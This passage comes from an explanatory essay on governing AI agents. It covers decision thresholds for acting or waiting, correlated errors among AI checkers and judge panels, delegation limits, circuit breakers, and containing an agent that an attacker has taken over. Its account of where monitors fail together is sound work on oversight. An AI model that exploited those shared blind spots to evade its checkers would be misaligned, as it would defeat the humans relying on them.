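| Erase the laptop | 40 | 100 |

Isolating is better than doing nothing once the probability of an intruder exceeds 1/1,801, or about 0.06%. Erasing is better than isolating only above 39/139, or 28%, because it loses 39 more hours if there is no intruder and saves only 100 if there is one. Someone who compared erasing only with doing nothing would get a threshold of about 2%, and would erase many laptops that needed only an hour's isolation. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 200 hours for doing nothing, 46 for erasing and 21 for isolating.

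With the detector from the first section, a single alarm (0.1%) justifies isolating the laptop, and two independent alarms (49.5%) justify erasing it. Weak evidence is enough for isolation because it ends automatically. Isolation also gives someone an hour to examine the laptop before anything irreversible happens. A step counts as reversible only if someone will reverse it in time, so suspending an account is not a mild action if the appeal takes three weeks.

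*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) turns this into a formal rule. It defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if it meets four conditions, which concern the meaning of the request, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's authority. The more severe the action, the more confident the agent must be that all four hold. An agent that is 95% sure of each condition may be only 81% sure of all four, so checking each one separately would make it overconfident. However, severity covers only F, and the threshold for shutting down a server should also depend on M, which is much larger if an intruder could reach the whole payroll than if they could read one file.

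F can be larger than it looks even when the action is only a warning. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, Paté-Cornell (1986) modeled people's response to an alert as depending on their memory of earlier ones. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* measured this effect in the United States and found that when an area's share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths in a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. An agent that alerts people freely because alerts seem harmless may similarly weaken its users' response to later alerts.

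### Alarms with a shared cause

The 49.5% figure for two alarms assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also trip the second, perhaps because both read the same faulty feed. In a billion checks, the 1,000 real events still produce about 980 double alarms, but the million or so false alarms produce 100,000. Two alarms are then real only about 1% of the time, which is high enough to justify isolating the laptop but far too low to justify erasing it. The second alarm multiplies the odds of a real event by 9.9 (0.99 divided by 0.1) instead of 990.

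Adding sensors does not help if the same fault can trip them all. If such a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, a billion checks will include about 100,000 unanimous false alarms, however many sensors there are. With at most 1,000 unanimous real alarms in those checks, the chance that a unanimous alarm is real can't exceed 1%.

This matters for AI agents because companies often use several language models to check one another, and models trained on similar data may misinterpret the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested this by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

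Ron and colleagues had coding agents write the same program using 23 models and three programming languages. They then took the 48 versions that passed a preliminary test and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

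Taking a majority vote of three versions still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio. But most of this gain came from outvoting a few very bad versions. At the 95th percentile, trios did little better than single versions (419 failures compared with 429), because a trio fails whenever two of its members make the same mistake.

Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence related to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

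Kohli calculates the panel's effective number of independent judges as k/(1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. Human annotators had also disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

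Buying the models from different companies only partly solves this problem, because models from different companies still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each judged 91% to 93% of the test pairs correctly, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent checkers each missed 8% of dangerous actions, both would miss 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would miss about 4.9%, so the second checker would catch fewer than half of the first one's misses instead of more than nine-tenths. The tests covered ordinary judging tasks, so these numbers are only a rough guide to dangerous actions.

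Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the smaller models made more mistakes. A mixed panel of 11 models reached the right verdict 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, so the most independent panel is not always the most accurate. Independence may also decline as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

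Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring independence for each pair of agent and checker by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. A ratio of one means the two are independent. If the checker misses 10% of the planted mistakes and 30% of the agent's own, the ratio is three, and the 10% figure greatly understates how often the checker misses the agent's mistakes. A change to either model requires a new test.

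Ghanem also prefers conventional software for any check it can perform. A program that compares an agent's claim with the raw log, or looks up a file on a protected list, can interpret much less than a language model can, but it will not misread a sentence in the same way as the agent. The direct sensor lines of 1980 were useful for a similar reason.

### When to wait

An agent that is unsure can pause before it acts. Let r be the share of false alarms that the pause would expose, and d the share of M that the delay would forfeit. An agent that acts at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. One that pauses, and then acts unless it has learned that the alarm is false, has an expected loss of (1 − p)(1 − r)F + pdM. Pausing is therefore better than acting at once when

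(1 − p)rF > pdM.

Suppose the probability that an intruder controls a company's main server is 60%. Shutting the server down by mistake would cost 400 hours of work, and shutting it down promptly in a real attack would save 600. The expected losses are:

| Choice | r | d | Expected loss (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 360 |
| Shut down at once | – | – | 160 |
| Check for ten minutes first | 70% | 10% | 84 |
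| The same check while the intruder deletes files | 70% | 50% | 228 |
| Wait for a reviewer who approves everything | 0% | 10% | 196 |

The ten-minute check is best unless the intruder is already doing damage quickly. Stronger evidence also weakens the case for waiting. If the probability of an intruder is 95%, the expected loss is 20 hours for shutting down at once and 63 hours for checking first.

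Doing nothing is also an option, and checking first is better than doing nothing only when p(1 − d)M > (1 − p)(1 − r)F. In the example, checking first is the best of the three choices when p is between about 18% and 82%. The doctor's two thresholds have the same structure, with testing in between.

Both conditions can hold only if r is greater than d. A pause that would expose 20% of false alarms but forfeit 30% of the benefit is never the best choice, whatever the probability and the losses. Anyone designing an approval step can therefore start by comparing r with d, without knowing how often attacks happen.

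A reviewer who guesses is no better than one who approves everything. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a share m of real alarms, d in both conditions becomes d + (1 − d)m. If delay alone loses 10% of the benefit, someone who rejects half of all alarms at random catches 50% of the false ones but loses 55% of the benefit in total. The share of the benefit a guesser loses is always at least as large as the share of false alarms they catch.

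The same holds for any pause that brings no useful information. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that a test makes sense only if its result may change the decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point about an agent's questions, but adds that an answer can also change what the agent is permitted to do. A company may reasonably want a named person to approve a dismissal or a large payment even if that person knows nothing the agent doesn't. Such an approval settles who is responsible, but the company should not count it as a check for errors.

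How much an agent can learn by waiting depends on when evidence arrives. In 1983, waiting five minutes for Soviet radar data would have revealed nothing, but waiting 15 minutes might have revealed the error. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* describes a harder case, in which an alert may have to go out before anyone can tell how strong the earthquake will be. A lack of signals can also be evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who must either warn of an attack or wait for more signals. Applying the model to Pearl Harbor, they found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which people misinterpreted at the time.

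In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies for American nuclear forces, ranging from launching on warning to launching only after impact. For each policy, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond. A company could usefully estimate both kinds of error for several waiting times before choosing one for its agents.

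The waiting rule doesn't count the reviewer's time. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) does, for a robot that can either attempt a repair or first ask a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The robot should ask when its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right, or less than 24% if the penalty for using the person's time is doubled.

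An agent can also use the wait to investigate. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is for the agent to search for the answer itself and ask a person after a certain number of searches fail. If that person is unavailable, the agent keeps searching as long as the likely benefit of another search outweighs the resources it uses.

Companies can measure r and m by planting known false alarms and known attacks among real cases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this as a way to notice when a reviewer's judgement is slipping. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Ghanem makes recording that view first a condition of approval, because a reviewer who has already read the agent's verdict is no longer independent of it.

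### What a delegation should specify

Some agents need authority in advance because the person who would approve an action may be asleep or the attack may be too fast. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may do so. The five levels of independence are observing, recommending, acting after approval, acting alone within limits, and passing limited authority to other agents. For example, an agent with permission to isolate laptops might still need approval each time.

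A delegation for the laptop agent might look like this:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Employees' laptops, but no servers or administrators' accounts |
| Conditions | An alarm from a named detector that passed its latest test |
| Expiry | Each isolation ends after an hour, and the authority itself after 90 days |
| Cap | Ten laptops an hour, counting all copies of the agent |
| Revocation | Any of three named people can withdraw the agent's access |
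| Lost contact | Existing isolations run out, and the agent may start new ones only up to the cap |

The agent should not be the only judge of whether the conditions hold. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that other parties confirm the real-world preconditions of a consequential action before the agent takes it. A payment agent, for instance, might need the warehouse to confirm that the goods have arrived. This protects against the agent misreading an invoice, provided the warehouse's system does not copy the agent's records.

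Limits also need enforcement outside the model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes controls for agents that manage clusters of computers, and assumes that an attacker has already taken over the agent. Separate software checks every command. An approval covers one exact command and expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. To stop an agent, staff revoke its credentials, which works even if the program keeps running. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the design works, but assuming a takeover is sensible for any agent that reads text from strangers.

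The cap on repeated actions protects against mistakes that are not apparent from any single decision. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database. Each restart looks reasonable on its own, but repeating it makes the outage worse. Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that stops the agent and hands the case to a person after repeated failures, or when an action has not improved the problem that prompted it.

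Lost contact is the hardest case to write a rule for. If the agent stops work when it loses contact, an attacker can stop it by cutting the link. If lost contact gives the agent more authority, as it gave Perimeter's crew, an attacker or a broken cable can meet one of the conditions for acting. For reversible actions, keeping the agent's existing authority and cap avoids both problems. For irreversible actions, the default should normally be to do nothing, because few companies face a loss comparable to the one Perimeter's designers feared.

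### Many agents at once

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each wrongly isolates a laptop from the network on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, there will be about 100 a day and hardly ever more than 150. If they all come from one flaw that makes every copy misfire on the same day, the average is still 100 a day, but all 10,000 errors happen on one day in 100. A test of a single copy would give the same error rate in both cases.

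This is why the cap in the table covers all copies together. A cap of ten laptops an hour for each copy would allow 100,000 isolations an hour. A company can also update its agents in stages, so that a new flaw reaches a few hundred copies before it reaches the rest. False alarms can use up a shared cap just before a real attack, so reaching the cap should alert a person who can raise it.

Different agents can still trigger one another. One agent might isolate computers that produce many failed log-ins, while another restarts programs that have lost their connection, which causes more failed log-ins. If each wrongful action causes g more on average, and g is below one, a single mistake leads to 1/(1 − g) wrongful actions in total, including the first. The total is two when g is 0.5 and ten when g is 0.9. When g is one or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops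 it. Testing each agent by itself would not reveal g.

Financial markets have the longest experience with this problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply within minutes and then largely recovered. Regulators later described trading programs rapidly passing the same futures contracts back and forth as prices dropped. The Chicago exchange's software then halted trading in those contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The five-second pause gave traders time to return and forfeited very little, so d was tiny. But the halt did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling until they sold for a penny.

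A badly designed circuit breaker can make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it. Investors probably rushed to sell after the 15-minute halt because they expected the market to close.

The two cases suggest that a breaker for AI agents should cover every system that can take part in the loop, and that a short pause with an easy restart is safer than a long shutdown. The evidence is indirect, because traders compete with one another and a company's agents mostly do not. Agents from different companies may be more like a market, because nobody can set a cap on all of them.

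### Approving each action or setting limits

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code beyond predefined constraints. They add that steps which look safe individually may combine into harm nobody foresaw, and that a person with access to the system can still say no. They cite the false alarm of June 1980 as a warning.

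They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control, but they do not ask for a person to approve every consequential action. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) come closer to asking for this by proposing explicit verification before an agent goes down a consequential path. But they also recommend letting agents do some things without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that need human judgement.

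The case for requiring human approval of every consequential action is strongest when the reviewer can see something the agent can't. In the 1980 alarm, the officers had data that had not passed through the faulty computer. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has no such advantage, so the 1980 alarm supports giving reviewers independent evidence as much as it supports requiring their approval.

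Ghanem argues for bounded autonomy, in which people set limits in advance and the agent acts freely within them. One piece of evidence is a 2025 contest in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, barred human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found, and discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The systems could fail without harming anyone, and tests could confirm whether a repair worked, but many company decisions lack both advantages.

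Ghanem also expects that when there are many actions to review, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than approving each action beforehand. Nobody has tested this directly, and a simple calculation casts doubt on it. A perfect reviewer who examines a random one in 20 actions finds 5% of the errors, which is about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's tired testers refused. Sampling does give a fair estimate of how often the agent is wrong, which the company can use to tighten the limits, but it comes too late to stop an irreversible mistake.

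The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on the action. Ghanem's framework, slightly simplified, gives these rules:

- An agent may act alone when someone can quickly reverse the action, or an independent check exists, and there is too little time for a person to review it.
- A person should approve each action that could do serious harm or is hard to reverse, if there is time for a proper review.
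- The agent should only advise when no independent check exists and either the stakes are high or an attacker could shape what the agent sees.
- Only people may change the limits themselves.

Ghanem would not let an agent take an action that falls outside its limits and cannot wait for approval. This is a good default, but the limits sometimes have to allow irreversible actions, as with Patriot's automatic mode in a heavy missile attack. A commander should authorise that mode only when many missiles are coming and few friendly aircraft are nearby, and the authority should end when either condition no longer holds.

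Mitchell and colleagues' point about unforeseen combinations is the hardest one for bounded autonomy to address. A list of permitted actions can address it for an agent that only isolates laptops, but a coding agent's list includes running code, which covers almost anything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls everything an agent can reach through its tools, permissions and connections its "action space". A sandbox restricts that space, so nobody has to list every harmful program in advance.
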